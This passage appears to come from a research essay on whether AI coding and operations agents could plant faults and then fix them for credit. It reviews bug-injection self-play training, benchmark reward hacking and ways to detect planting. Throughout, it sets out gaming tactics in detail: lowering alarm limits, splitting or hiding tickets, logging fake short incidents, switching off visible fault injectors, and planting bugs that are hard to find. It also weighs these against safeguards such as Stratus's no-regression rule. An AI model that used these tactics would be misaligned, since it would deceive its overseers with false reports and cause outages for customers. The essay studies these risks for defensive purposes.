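The system also turns failed repairs into new tasks by applying the failed patch on top of the original bug and giving the result to the fixer. These extra faults are accidental and look more like developers' everyday mistakes than deleted code does. The fixer isn't rewarded for adding faults, because the failed attempt has already received −1 and only the later attempt gets credit for a later repair. Wei and colleagues reuse failures only once per bug because further rounds would be more likely to repeat bugs they already had.

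After this training, a model with 32 billion parameters scored 10.4 percentage points higher on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked tasks, and 7.8 points higher on SWE-bench Pro. The model also did better than a copy trained on the same projects with bug reports and tests that people had written or selected. Both roles seem to matter, since a copy that only repaired bugs from earlier self-play runs improved less, and a copy that only injected bugs got worse at repair.

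In *SWE-growth*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gained much less from their own version of the method. Their model went from 27.7% to 29.1% on SWE-bench Pro, a gain about as large as the variation between their test runs. They used a different model and started from only 101 bugs, so this is not a strict replication. Their diagnosis came from a trial with 63 injected bugs. The fixer failed all four of its attempts on 47 of them, which left the training algorithm no successes to learn from on those bugs.

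To address this, Liang and colleagues reward the injector only for bugs useful for training. A bug qualifies if a separate teacher model can repair it reliably and the fixer never can, or if the fixer succeeds sometimes but less often than the teacher. The fixer also learns from the teacher's successful repairs. With these changes, the fixer reached 31.7%, compared with 29.9% when they added the teacher's repairs to ordinary self-play without changing the injector's reward.

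### Keeping the bugs realistic

Tests can confirm that a program is broken, but not that anyone would plausibly have broken it that way. Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, studied what happens when an injector can make any edit it likes. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on short Python programs, again in both roles. The fixer earns 1 if its program passes every test and 0 otherwise. The injector's reward depends on four repair attempts:

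- −1 if the edited program doesn't run or still passes every test
- −0.2 if all four attempts succeed or all four fail
- 1 if between 25% and 75% of them succeed

With four attempts, that middle band covers every mixed result, so a bug that the fixer repairs three times earns as much as one it repairs once. Under the Self-Play SWE-RL formula, the first bug would earn −0.35 and the second 0.55. The band rewards bugs that the fixer can learn from, without pushing the injector towards the hardest of them.

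Training a model to plant bugs as well as fix them doesn't make the planted bugs realistic. The fixer kept getting better at the injector's bugs during training, but its results on realistic bugs rose and then fell, with the largest drop on bugs that people had written or edited. Choi and colleagues call this distribution drift. It persisted when separate models played the two roles, so the likely cause is the reward rather than the shared weights.

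Their remedy is to anchor training to 900 reference bugs. People made a quarter of these by editing correct programs and another quarter by editing a model's faulty code. The rest are mistakes two language models made while trying to write correct code. The injector gets a small bonus when its edit resembles the reference edits more closely than its recent edits have on average. The fixer also trains on some of the reference bugs. The table gives the percentage of new bugs each model repaired in one attempt.

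| Source of the bugs | Original model | Self-play | Anchored self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 58.3 | 63.7 | 65.0 |
| People editing a model's code | 30.8 | 31.5 | 37.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 7.1 | 8.7 | 21.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 7.0 | 12.6 | 21.3 |
| Average | 25.8 | 29.1 | 36.1 |

Self-play without the anchor still beat the original model on every kind of bug. This is consistent with the drift because Choi and colleagues used separate validation tasks to choose which version of each model to test, so they could pick one from before the worst of the decline. The two parts of the anchor, the bonus and the reference practice, work much better together. The bonus alone brought the average to 30.9%, and the reference practice alone brought it to 29.5%.

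A model trained this way also gets better at writing bugs that could pass for honest mistakes. For example, one program draws a chart for each name in a list and saves the charts. Before training, the injector added a simple artificial error to the program. After anchored training, the injector left out the step that removes duplicate names, and it made the program mishandle errors and return the wrong value.

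### How an injector can earn rewards for useless bugs

When Wei and colleagues simply told the injector to introduce bugs, it tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0. They got better results by telling it to remove substantial pieces of code, and the best results by alternating between that instruction and one to undo old changes from the project's history.

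The difficulty reward contributed surprisingly little. When Wei and colleagues instead rewarded the injector for any bug that passed the checks, regardless of difficulty, the fixer improved almost as much. They suggest that a single noisy number contains too little information about what makes a bug hard. In their experiment, the prompts and checks apparently mattered more than the reward formula for producing useful bugs.

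A cleverer injector could exploit the reward formula. Wei and colleagues describe one that adds a function which fails at random, at the rate that earns the highest reward, and scrambles the rest of the code so that the fixer can't find it. The fixer's best response is to change nothing, since the tests sometimes pass by chance. The injector is rewarded every time and the fixer learns nothing. A less capable injector could settle on one narrow kind of bug and hide it a little better each time the fixer improved. Wei and colleagues did not report either strategy in training. To prevent both, they recommend using large and varied collections of real code, keeping the injector close to its original instructions, and stopping training before it has fully explored the rules.

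Both roles can also fail together if nobody checks the fixer's answers against real results. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) studies a simpler game, in which one role writes a Python function and the other predicts its output. It reports that training can collapse when the predictor's reward doesn't come from running the code, and that it collapses faster if the writer does have access to the true answers. Self-Play SWE-RL and Anchored Self-Play avoid this problem because they judge every repair by running real tests.

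The designers want a better fixer, and rewarding difficulty is only a proxy for that. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes 1 − s as a common reward for setting tasks and proposes instead rewarding the task-setter for how its tasks change the solver. An injector with that reward would gain nothing from a random failure, since the fixer can't learn from one.

### Why a deployed agent would prefer easy bugs

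In Self-Play SWE-RL the injector and the fixer want opposite things, even though they are the same model. Each attempt earns only the reward for its own role, so the injector loses when the fixer finds a bug easy. The last column of the first table shows what would happen if a single agent collected both rewards. For any bug that the fixer repairs at least once, the sum is

(1 − 1.8s) + (2s − 1) = 0.2s

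which is highest when every repair succeeds. Pooling the two rewards is enough to make trivial bugs the most profitable, despite the penalty for injecting them.

A per-fix score pools the credit in this way and doesn't penalise easy bugs, so it favours them even more strongly. An agent that had learned only the injector's preference for hard bugs would be rather bad at exploiting such a score.

Memory could change that. In self-play, the fixer starts with no record of what the injector did. A deployed agent may keep notes or read the project's history, so it could easily repair a bug it had planted, even one that was hard for anyone else to find. If the customer also paid more for harder repairs, practice at writing difficult, realistic bugs would become valuable.

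### Does the skill carry over to deployment?

These experiments measured how well the models repaired bugs, not whether they broke code without being asked. Wei et al. and Liang et al. warn that people could misuse bug injection to produce defective software, which is a different risk from a model injecting bugs unprompted. Bug injection also has good uses, such as seeding faults that auditors use to test agents.

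There are reasons to expect little carry-over to ordinary maintenance. The injector's prompt states its job clearly, and an ordinary maintenance request looks nothing like it. The model also makes many repairs in the same training, and it loses a point whenever it leaves a test failing. It never earns credit for breaking something and then repairing it within a single attempt, so it gets no practice at the sequence that a per-fix score would reward.

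The closest contrary evidence comes from *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025), which tested models trained on examples in which users explicitly asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. On new coding tasks where no one asked for insecure code, these models still wrote it about as often as models trained on the same code without such requests.

Other results in the same paper are more reassuring. Tan and colleagues trained a model on all-caps Spanish answers with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." Once they removed the instruction, the model almost always answered in English, though often still in capitals. Naming a habit in the instruction can keep it from spreading. The injector's prompt also states its job explicitly, but so did the requests for insecure code, so these results don't settle whether the habit would spread in self-play.

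In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) looked for broader harm from the same kind of training. GPT-4.1, trained on examples of insecure code that users had requested, gave almost no hostile or harmful answers to ordinary questions. When the questions resembled the training requests, for instance by mentioning materials for a class, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. For GPT-4o the figure was only 0.3%. The questions were on general topics such as gender roles, so the results are not direct evidence about planting bugs. But they show that a model can look safe in a standard test and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training data.

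Self-play may be less likely to cause misalignment because its models learn from their own attempts, while the insecure-code models copied examples they had not written. In a separate experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-4.1 on its own deliberately wrong trivia answers and another on a different model's. When they repeated the exact training instruction, the first copy gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time and the second 21.6%. However, training on its own answers did not help Qwen3-32B in a similar test. All of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates examples, so none of them tested what happens when a model is rewarded for breaking code.

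It is therefore an open question whether self-play makes a model more likely to plant bugs in deployment, but an experiment could answer it without much new training. Wei and colleagues have already trained three versions of one model, one to both inject and fix bugs, one only to fix them and one only to inject them. Researchers could give all three the same long maintenance job, with no mention of injecting bugs. The prompt would promise credit for each repair in half of the runs, and only for software that kept working in the other half. The researchers would count how often each version broke a working function and later repaired it.

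If the model trained in both roles did this more often than the fixer-only model under both promises, the habit of breaking things would probably have carried over. If it did so only when repairs earned credit, that would meet the third part of the test for a planted fault. Comparing each model with itself under the two promises matters because the models differ in skill, and a better fixer causes fewer accidental faults, which could hide a small number of planted ones. Some prompts should also resemble the injector's training, for example by asking for a test script and a patch in the same format, because the habit might appear only when the wording is familiar.

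## What goes wrong when operations agents are scored on alerts resolved and tickets closed?

Suppose the web shop's checkout service leaks memory. Every night the memory fills up, an alert arrives, and an operations agent restarts the service. Checkouts fail for one minute during the restart. The shop also has one ordinary outage a month, which takes 30 minutes to repair. The table compares a month with the leak to a month after somebody has repaired it.

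| Measure | Restarted every night | Leak repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts resolved | 31 | 1 |
| Tickets closed | 31 | 1 |
| Mean time to recovery | 1.9 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Incident count | 31 | 1 |
| Downtime | 60 minutes | 30 minutes |

The first three measures make the month with the leak look better. Mean time to recovery (MTTR) is the average length of an incident, and the thirty one-minute incidents bring that average down so far that the long one barely shows. The other two measures look better with the leak repaired. Downtime matters because reliability engineers usually work to an error budget, the amount of failure that a target allows. A target of 99.9% availability over 30 days allows 43.2 minutes of downtime, so the shop meets its target only if the leak is repaired.

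The agent didn't cause the leak, so it hasn't planted anything. It has only found a fault that pays again every night.

### How an agent could raise each measure

An alert is an automatic message that some monitored value has crossed a limit. Counting resolved alerts rewards an agent more for planting a fault than counting repaired faults does, because a single fault can set off several alerts. An agent that can edit the alarms could invent work even more easily, without planting a fault. It could lower a limit until ordinary traffic crosses it, then restore the limit and record the alert as resolved.

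A ticket is a written record of a problem that a person or program opens. If an agent plants a fault, customers' complaints about it produce tickets, and an agent that can open its own tickets can split one repair across ten of them. An agent can also hide a fault by closing its ticket as a duplicate or as a problem it couldn't reproduce.

A lower mean time to recovery is better, so the agent can improve its score by adding short incidents. If it planted ten one-minute faults in the month without the leak, the average would fall from 30 minutes to 3.6. Recording ten one-minute incidents that never happened would lower it just as much without affecting customers. Closing an incident before the service has recovered also shortens the average. Datadog's *What Is MTTR?* leaves a company's engineers to decide what counts as resolved, but an agent that marks its own incidents as resolved would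 in effect make that decision.

Scoring an agent on its incident count has a different effect, because planted and invented incidents both make the score worse. The main danger is that the agent will hide incidents. It could schedule the nightly restart for just before the alert, which would remove thirty incidents from the count while customers lost the same thirty minutes. Planting incidents improves the agent's score only if the company rewards a fall from an earlier count that the agent could inflate, as with the net score.

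An error budget is the hardest of the five to exploit by planting faults, since an outage uses up the budget whoever caused it. But the budget includes only the failures that the monitoring records. And if the agent is scored only on whether the target is met, faults that fit within the unused budget don't lower its score. In the month without the leak, the shop has 13 minutes left in its budget. If the agent earns a separate bonus for each repair, it could plant thirteen one-minute faults and still meet the target.

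### Can recovery time detect an improvement?

Reliability engineers distrusted some of these measures before anyone applied them to agents. In the summary of a conference talk, de Vesine and Luck of the monitoring company Datadog warn that recovery times and raw incident counts produce "spurious insights and perverse incentives." The leak is an example of a perverse incentive. Spurious insights can arise even when everyone is honest, because incidents vary so much in length.

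In the Google report *Incident Metrics in SRE*, Davidovič used simulation to test whether average recovery times can show that a change has helped. The simulation, which Benninghoff (2025) summarises in *Measuring Incident Duration*, draws two random samples of incidents, shortens every incident in one by 10%, and compares the averages. The average did not reliably reveal the improvement, and it often appeared to improve when nothing had changed. The median and the 95th percentile did little better.

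Benninghoff then ran his own version, assuming that half of all incidents end within about 70 minutes and one in twenty lasts more than nine hours. He compared geometric means, which are less distorted by very long incidents than ordinary averages are, and counted an improvement as detected when a standard statistical test found it.

| Incidents in each sample | Reduction in length | Detected |
|---|---|---|
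| 100 | 10% | 9% of the time |
| 1,000 | 10% | 47% |
| 4,000 | 10% | 96% |
| 100 | 25% | 38% |
| 100 | 50% | 97% |

Few companies have 4,000 incidents to compare. Conference slides published by USENIX, an association for computing professionals, show that the busiest of three companies in Google's data had 609 incidents in 2019, while the other two had 173 and 103. At that rate, the busiest would need about six and a half years of records from before the change and as many from after it.

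Engineers disagree about what to do instead. The people behind the VOID, a collection of public incident reports, want companies to stop using recovery-time data. According to InfoQ's *Analyzing Incident Data across Organizations*, their alternatives are targets for the service users receive and measures of how much coordination an incident demanded. Benninghoff agrees that the plain average misleads, but he would keep recovery times for comparisons across many organisations. His figures depend on incident lengths following a particular skewed distribution, and according to the VOID, some organisations' incidents don't follow it.

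Because of the noise, a company that buys an agent that really does repair everything 10% faster will probably see no measurable benefit after a year, whereas the nightly restarts cut the shop's average by a factor of fifteen. A sudden large fall in recovery time could mean that the agent is excellent, but the buyer should first check whether the number of short incidents has gone up. Noise gives less protection against gaming during training, where a developer can simulate thousands of incidents and the algorithm can pick up small advantages from either better repairs or tricks.

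### Does a cleared alert earn credit?

Benchmarks for operations agents need a way to tell when a fault is gone, and a cleared alert is the easiest sign to check. ITBench, which tests agents on live systems, includes 18 mitigation problems, in which the agent must restore the service but need not remove the root cause. In *STRATUS*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) describe an operations agent, Stratus, that solved nine of them. In eight of those nine, it restarted the failing components one by one. The program that injected the faults didn't recognise a component after a restart, so the fault never came back. The researchers acknowledge that restarting may not work in practice, especially for lasting faults such as a wrong setting or defective hardware.

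*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark by an overlapping team, treats those eight problems as a warning about reward hacking. According to the paper, a generic loop of restarts clears the alert without repairing the defect, and the agent gets full credit. The two descriptions differ slightly on the cause. In one, the simulated fault was too fragile, and in the other, the test of success was too weak. Under either description, the restart that leaves the shop's leak in place is enough to pass.

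AIOpsLab, another live benchmark, has 13 mitigation problems and scores detection, localisation, diagnosis and mitigation as separate tasks. Stratus solved nine of the 13. Chen and his co-authors found that in each of these it had dealt with the root cause or the conditions that triggered the failure, so it doesn't seem to have succeeded just by clearing alerts. But Clark and colleagues point out that in both AIOpsLab and ITBench, the fault injectors run as components the agent can see, so it could find one and switch it off. In six of ITBench's 36 scenarios, switching off the injector is the only possible solution, because a tool produces the symptoms directly and there is no defect to repair.

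SREGym introduces real defects, such as a wrong network port or a disk that returns read errors, and hides the tools that inject them from the agent. It has 90 problems, each on a running application with simulated users. The agent first submits a diagnosis, which a language model grades against nine yes-or-no questions. When the agent declares the repair finished, a program written for that problem checks whether the defect is gone and the system is healthy. The program checks the state of the software and whether users' requests succeed, without relying on alerts.

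For some failures, the benchmark also has to keep checking the system after a repair. In one problem, a hotel-booking service gives up on each internal request after 50 milliseconds and retries up to 30 times. A brief shortage of processing power makes requests time out, the retries overload the service, and the overload continues after the shortage has ended. A system like this can seem to recover and then relapse, so a single check soon after the repair could credit a fix that didn't work. The memory leak also requires later checks, because a restarted service looks healthy until the following night.

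Mitigation rates ranged from 40.4% to 78.5% across Stratus, Claude Code and Codex with various models. An earlier version of the paper gave 57.3% as the lowest rate, but its breakdown by problem type implies about 40% for the weakest combination of agent and model, so the newer figure looks like a correction.

Even a careful check of the system can't show that the agent understood what it did. Agents that misdiagnosed the failure still restored the service between 22% and 62% of the time. Some applied a familiar remedy that happened to work. Others noticed that the failure persisted and kept trying, which is reasonable in an emergency.

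Agents also repaired the wrong thing. In one problem, the front page of an online shop had lost the setting for where to find the shopping cart. Stratus noticed that the product catalogue had little memory, raised its limit and never looked at the front page. SREGym scored this as a failure, but a count of closed tickets could have scored it as a success without anyone acting dishonestly.

*AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes how Google tests its own operations agents every night on recent real incidents. A mitigation counts as correct only if it exactly matches a reference answer, down to the specific program and version. Many of the reference answers come from the on-call engineers, who confirm what they did during the incident. An agent can't pass by silencing an alarm unless the engineers did so too. But if they restarted the leaking service every night,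 restarting it would be the correct answer.

### Stratus and the no-regression rule

Stratus has a safeguard against making things worse while it tries to help. It measures how bad the current state s is with a severity score,

μ(s) = w₁|A| + w₂|V| + w₃|L|

where |A| is the number of active alerts, |V| the number of broken service commitments, |L| the number of unhealthy machines, and each w a positive weight. A total crash has infinite severity.

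Stratus makes its changes in batches of at most 20 commands. It records the system's state, runs the batch and measures the severity again. If the severity is no higher than before, the changes stay. Otherwise a separate undo agent reverses them in order. Only one agent may change the system at a time, and Stratus rejects any command that it can't reverse. It turns some destructive commands into reversible ones, for instance by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

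Suppose the severity is 15 and Stratus replaces a faulty program. Shutting down the old copies raises the severity to 22, and starting the new ones brings it down to 11, so Stratus keeps the change. If the replacement is broken too, the severity might go from 15 to 24 and then to 30. Stratus would then restore the old program, bringing the severity back to 15.

The rule helps Stratus solve problems as well as limit damage. With GPT-4o as its model, Stratus solved 69.2% of AIOpsLab's mitigation problems. It solved 15.4% when allowed only one attempt, and 23.1% when it could retry but not undo its failed attempts, apparently because each failure left the system harder to repair. The differences amount to only a few problems out of 13, but they suggest that agents often need their failed repairs undone before they can succeed.

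The rule only partly protects against planting. It would reverse a batch that visibly broke something, but a slow leak wouldn't raise the severity until long after the check. Raising an alarm's limit lowers |A|, so it counts as an improvement. And because the rule only requires that the severity not rise, an agent could clear one alert while causing another of equal weight. If a customer paid for each resolved alert, the agent could alternate between the two faults indefinitely and earn a point with every batch. Requiring the severity to fall would end that loop, but the rule would then also reverse harmless changes that prepare for a later repair.

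The guarantee also doesn't cover what happens inside a batch. Customers who use the system while the severity is 30 still lose their orders, even if Stratus restores the system a few minutes later. An agent could cause many short outages and satisfy the rule each time.

### When the repair does the damage

In the live tests that Tian and colleagues ran for SRE-Marathon, some agents left users worse off than if nobody had intervened. The benchmark adds up the share of user traffic that fails or is too slow, then divides the total by that of a run with the same faults and no agent. With the model Kimi K2.5, four of the ten methods came out well above 100%:

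| Method | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| RAG | 150.5% | 93.5% |
| COCA | 132.3% | 87.6% |
| Codex | 131.7% | 85.6% |
| OpsMem | 124.3% | 77.4% |

RAG, which retrieves current system data and writes one repair plan each time it runs, had the worst result. It correctly located about 40% of the faults but repaired none of them. Only 1.5% of its actions fell outside the services affected by the incident it was working on, so the problem was apparently that its changes to the affected services did more harm than good.

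Comparing these methods with a run that had no agent gives good evidence that they caused the extra disruption, although each figure averages runs on only three applications. It doesn't give any evidence that the agents had a motive to plant faults. Poor judgement by the model is a simpler explanation, because the agents earned nothing for repairing damage they had caused, and the same four methods reduced disruption when they used GPT-5.6 Luna.

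There is less evidence from live services. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of cloud software research, cites an operations agent called DualLane with 7.1% agent-induced errors after more than a year in production. The review cautions that all of the production reports were written by the companies that built the agents, and that nobody has independently replicated them. The 7.1% figure also doesn't separate errors the agent caused through carelessness from errors it caused deliberately.

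Clark and colleagues also mention a March 2026 Business Insider report that Amazon tightened its controls on code after several outages, one of them caused by AI. They cite it as an example of AI-generated code failing in production, so the damage came from new code rather than an attempted repair. Nothing in their account suggests that an agent stood to gain from the outage.

Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software reliability, responds in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026) to a proposal that agents should handle alerts first and call a person only when they get stuck. He accepts that this will often work, but he fears an incident so complex that the agents can't handle it but try anyway, make it worse, and keep intervening while people struggle to work out what is happening. He can imagine engineers having to fight the agents for control. This is a forecast, and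 the agents in it are sincerely trying to repair the service.

None of these cases shows an agent planting a fault. The agents made bad changes, or might make one in Hochstein's scenario, but nobody has found that they expected credit for cleaning up afterwards. But Hochstein's scenario suggests how a planted fault could escape notice. By the time a person joins an incident, the agent may have changed the system a dozen times, and one more fault among the failed repairs would not stand out.

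Google's safeguards are mostly meant to keep such accidents small. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe agents with their own limited permissions, caps on how quickly they can act, and a trial mode that predicts the effect of a change before it is made. The tools that make the changes should be unable to take down all of production, whoever calls them. These limits would also reduce the damage from planted faults, but they would probably still allow a one-minute fault in the checkout service.

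### Who decides that a ticket is resolved?

When a company sells a support agent at a price per resolved ticket, the definition of "resolved" affects how much the buyer pays. Atlassian's billing, for example, depends on whether the agent hands the customer over to a human. Handovers are easy to record, which makes them convenient for billing, but the absence of one is weak evidence that the customer got help. The customer may have solved the problem alone, given up, or bought from another shop.

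A seller paid on this basis has a reason to make handovers difficult. The agent could ask one more question before offering to transfer the customer to a person, or answer so confidently that the customer doesn't think to insist on a transfer. Either tactic would be a form of concealment. Asking customers to confirm that the answer worked would give better evidence, but many satisfied customers never reply, so the seller would lose payment for honest work.

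How a contract counts reopened tickets matters even more for self-created work. Suppose an agent handles 100 tickets at $1 each, and 20 of the customers come back with the same problem, which the agent then solves. If each return counts as a new ticket, the seller earns $120, compared with $100 if the agent had solved every problem the first time. The seller would earn more for worse answers even if the agent had no plan to bring anyone back.

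If the seller instead refunds the first payment when a customer returns, both agents earn $100, and the careless one has no advantage apart from any money it saves by answering faster. A time limit on refunds brings part of the problem back. With a three-day limit, the seller earns a second payment if a repair fails after four days but not if it fails overnight, so it would do better with repairs that fail slowly.

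The contract also has to define "the same problem." If a customer's checkout fails on Monday and again on Tuesday, they may open two tickets with different wording, and software that compares only the text could treat them as unrelated. If the leak causes a complaint every night, an agent that apologises and restarts the service could bill for thirty resolutions a month. A buyer could prevent this by paying once for each underlying cause, but somebody would then have to find the cause, which restarting the service doesn't do.

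## Could current benchmarks reveal an agent that plants faults?

Most current benchmarks could not reveal an agent that plants faults, because they give it nothing to gain from planting them and then delete the evidence. In a benchmark like SWE-bench, the bug is already in the code when the agent starts, and the designers have already chosen the tests. *The Verification Horizon* describes how developers check each fail-to-pass test on both the faulty and the repaired code before training with it, which they cannot do for a fault the agent has not yet caused.

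Suppose an agent repairing the matplotlib formatter also breaks the function that draws legends. Its grade stays the same if it undoes the damage or no test covers legends, and drops if a pass-to-pass test fails. After grading, the benchmark discards that copy of the code and starts the next task from a clean one. No user complains about the legends, so the agent never gets a chance to earn credit for repairing them.

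Training on separate tasks like these gives no direct reward for planting faults either, because an honest repair already earns the maximum. The training system in *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments* (2025) restores the original tests before grading, as Self-Play SWE-RL does.

### What a reset hides

In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) had agents work through up to 40 SWE-bench Pro tasks in a single session, keeping their conversation and their own files throughout. In one pilot run, which the researchers later excluded, a configuration mistake left the developers' fixes in the project's hidden history. The agents found the fixes during the early tasks, and by the third task they were succeeding every time. The exploit never appeared when agents started each task afresh, because every reset erased what they had learned.

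Planting faults requires even more continuity, since the broken code has to survive until somebody rewards its repair. In the main experiments by Froger and colleagues, the agent's memory carried over, but each task began from the project's own version of the code, so any damage from earlier tasks disappeared. SWE-Maintain keeps the agent's code but takes its tasks from the project's history. In SWE-CI, a test the agent broke can become the agent's next task, but the repair earns no separate credit. SREGym injects all the faults itself.

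Training can span several tasks too. Froger and colleagues trained a model on runs of six personal-assistant tasks, and rewarded its work on each task except the last with

R = 0.85 × (result of this task) + 0.15 × (average result of the later tasks)

The second term rewards useful preparation, such as writing a script that helps with a later task. It would also reward leaving an easy fault behind if that fault could become a later task. That couldn't happen here because people had written all the tasks beforehand, but it could if a company trained an agent the same way on live tickets.

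### A closer test of open-ended maintenance

SWE-sweep, released in November 2026, comes closest to the kind of work in which an agent could have reason to plant faults. Lieret and colleagues searched the history of 100 projects for the moment when each contained the most known bugs at once. To estimate when a bug first appeared, they found the last edit to the lines that its fix later changed, then ran tests to confirm that the bug was present. They kept 4,068 bugs from 704,386 candidates. The agent gets each project's code from the chosen moment, without the project's history or internet access, and is told to "find as many real bugs as you can" and fix them. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, resolved 4.7% of the bugs, and Claude Opus 5 resolved 1.3%.

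On this benchmark, an agent gains nothing by planting a fault. It earns credit only for repairing bugs that were listed before it started, each with a hidden test that was already failing. If the agent breaks a working function, that fault can't be on the list, because a test for the function would have passed at the start. Before grading, the benchmark also restores the project's original test suite and runs all of it. If the suite detects damage the agent left behind, the agent loses credit for every repair in the project.

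The prompt doesn't mention the list, though, so an agent might assume every repair counted and plant a fault anyway. If it repaired the fault before submitting, neither the score nor the final patch would show it, but the records of the run could. Lieret and colleagues graded the code at intermediate points as well as at the end, and so found agents that had undone their own repairs. Researchers could search the same records for the reverse pattern, in which a working function fails and later passes again.

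The fixed list has a serious drawback, because the agent earns no credit for repairing real bugs that aren't on it. GPT-5.6 Sol's 4.7% amounts to about 190 bugs. Language models that read its final patches counted between 3,843 and 4,427 distinct attempted fixes, so about one attempt in twenty earned credit. Opus 5 made about 390 attempts, and roughly one in seven earned credit. The models that counted the attempts didn't check whether the fixes worked, but other evidence suggests that many of the bugs were real. In *PROBE*, a panel of models confirmed 84% of a sample of agents' bug reports that matched nothing on the maintainers' list.

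### Is planting a fault easier than finding one?

Lieret and colleagues repeated the test on 20 of the projects, which contained 684 bugs, and gave the agents different kinds of help. The table shows the percentage of bugs that each of two models resolved.

| Help given | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| Names of the files to change | 11.0 | 4.8 |
| Lines to change | 19.2 | 10.7 |
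| Bug reports | 75.3 | 36.8 |
| Bug reports and lines, with a separate run for each bug | 87.3 | 82.9 |

Sol resolved almost sixteen times as many bugs when it had the bug reports, so finding bugs is harder than repairing them. In *Active-SWE*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2026) found a smaller gap in the same direction. On a subset of their tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 59% with a bug report and 26% when it was told only which files to review.

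An agent that has just planted a fault already knows what to restore and where, which is more help than any row of the table provides. Planting and repairing a fault should therefore take much less effort than finding and repairing a real one. This is an inference, because neither experiment measured planting. Luna's results suggest that weaker models would gain the most from planting faults, since they are bad at finding bugs but repair most of them once someone points them out.

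How much an agent would save by planting bugs instead of finding them depends on which repairs earn credit. Sol's runs cost an average of $72.30 per project, or about $38 for each listed bug it resolved but less than $2 for each bug it attempted to fix. If a customer paid for any genuine repair, Sol could earn credit by searching honestly at a fraction of the $38, and planting would have less of an advantage. Planting also takes more effort than changing a line and changing it back, because the fault has to get past the existing tests and then someone has to notice it.

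### Designs that would reward planting

The obvious way for benchmarks to stop ignoring real bugs is to let agents help decide what earns credit, for example by writing the tests, filing the tickets or reporting the bugs themselves. These designs rule out planted faults only if the agent couldn't have changed the code before scoring began.

*Active-SWE* checks whether an agent fixes known bugs, and also requires it to write tests for any other bugs it claims to have fixed. These tests must fail on the original code and pass on the repaired code, and a second model checks that every claimed bug has such a test. Opus 4.8 met this standard on 75.0% of tasks. A test for a planted fault can't meet it, because the original code predates the agent and the test would pass there. But if the web shop's owner used the same rule each week and took Monday's code as the original, the agent could get credit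 for fixing faults it had planted over the weekend, just as it could under a net score. The rule is also weak against invented work, since a test can fail before a change and pass after it even if the old behaviour was correct.

It is safer to have different agents write the code and the tests. In *WitnessGym* (2026), agents write tests that expose bugs somebody has already injected, and they may not change the production code. *MAS-OPD* (2026) trains one agent to write programs and another to write tests, and scores the tests against a reference solution so that the test writer isn't rewarded for the program writer's work. *Code-A1* (2026) describes training methods in which one model writes both. That model could raise its pass rate by writing easier tests, much as Claude did in the compiler project.

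GitHub already has agents that file the work they receive credit for. One of them, Discussion Task Miner, reads developers' discussions and turns suggestions into tickets. When a coding agent completes one of these tickets, GitHub attributes the accepted change to Discussion Task Miner. By GitHub's count, 60 of its 105 proposed changes had been merged. GitHub uses this count to measure usefulness, and nothing suggests that it trains or pays an agent on it. But if the agent that filed the tickets could also edit the product, it could create the problems it reports. GitHub's *Agent of the Day* (2026) introduces a daily analysis of coding agents by asking whether they "create more work than they saved." That analysis follows each change until somebody merges or closes it. To answer the question, GitHub would also have to link later repairs to the changes that made them necessary.

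Rewarding an agent only for bug reports confirmed by a panel like the one in *PROBE* wouldn't help, because the panel would correctly confirm a planted fault too.

### An experiment that could detect planting

To detect planted faults, researchers would need a project that keeps every change the agent makes. Scripted users would run the software after each task and send the agent a ticket whenever something failed. The researchers would also supply tickets for real bugs, some of them hard, so that the agent always had honest work as an alternative to planting faults.

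One group of agents would earn a point for every ticket they closed. The other would receive a net score, with the opening count taken before they had access to the code. Half the prompts in each group would explain the scoring, and the rest would only ask the agent to maintain the project. If the model hadn't trained on either score, the runs without an explanation would have the same setup in both groups, so any difference in their results would show how much results vary by chance.

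*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes agents that behaved worse when given a vague incentive, such as a remark that "performance is measured by throughput," than when explicitly ordered to reach a target. An order may make the conflict with other rules so obvious that the agent refuses. Researchers should therefore test agents with the score stated both ways.

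All groups need the same continuity between tasks, because long sessions change how agents work even when they aren't rewarded for repairs. Froger and colleagues found that DeepSeek v4 Pro edited existing test files 542 times in long sessions, compared with 56 when it did the same tasks separately. If researchers compared long sessions scored per fix with short sessions scored on a net basis, they could mistake the effect of session length for planting. Varying the agent's memory separately from the code would also help. *EvoLink-Bench* (2026) either resets both or preserves both. Keeping the code while erasing the memory would show whether agents plant faults only when they can remember where they put them.

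The researchers would run a full set of hidden checks after every change to match each new failure to the change that caused it. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, argues that any benchmark for agents that change over time needs this kind of control over causes. The main result would be the number of faults an agent caused and later repaired for credit.

More such faults under the per-fix score wouldn't prove planting, because agents might introduce them by hurrying through tickets. To rule this out, the researchers could tell some agents on the per-fix score that new tickets would go to a different agent. These agents could still raise their scores by hurrying, but not by planting faults. The researchers could also vary the number of waiting tickets, since an agent with an empty queue has the most to gain from planting and the least reason to hurry.

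| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Agents told about the per-fix score cause more faults, but only if they will receive the tickets | Planting |
| They cause more faults whoever receives the tickets | Carelessness |
| Models trained on the per-fix score cause more faults even when the prompt hides it, but only in code they will repair | A habit of planting learned in training |
| All groups cause about the same number of faults | No planting large enough for the experiment to detect |

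The first result would be even stronger evidence of planting if the extra faults appeared mostly when the queue was short and the agent repaired them by restoring the exact line it had changed. The last result would be evidence against planting by that model in that setting, unless the agents had recognised the experiment as a test.

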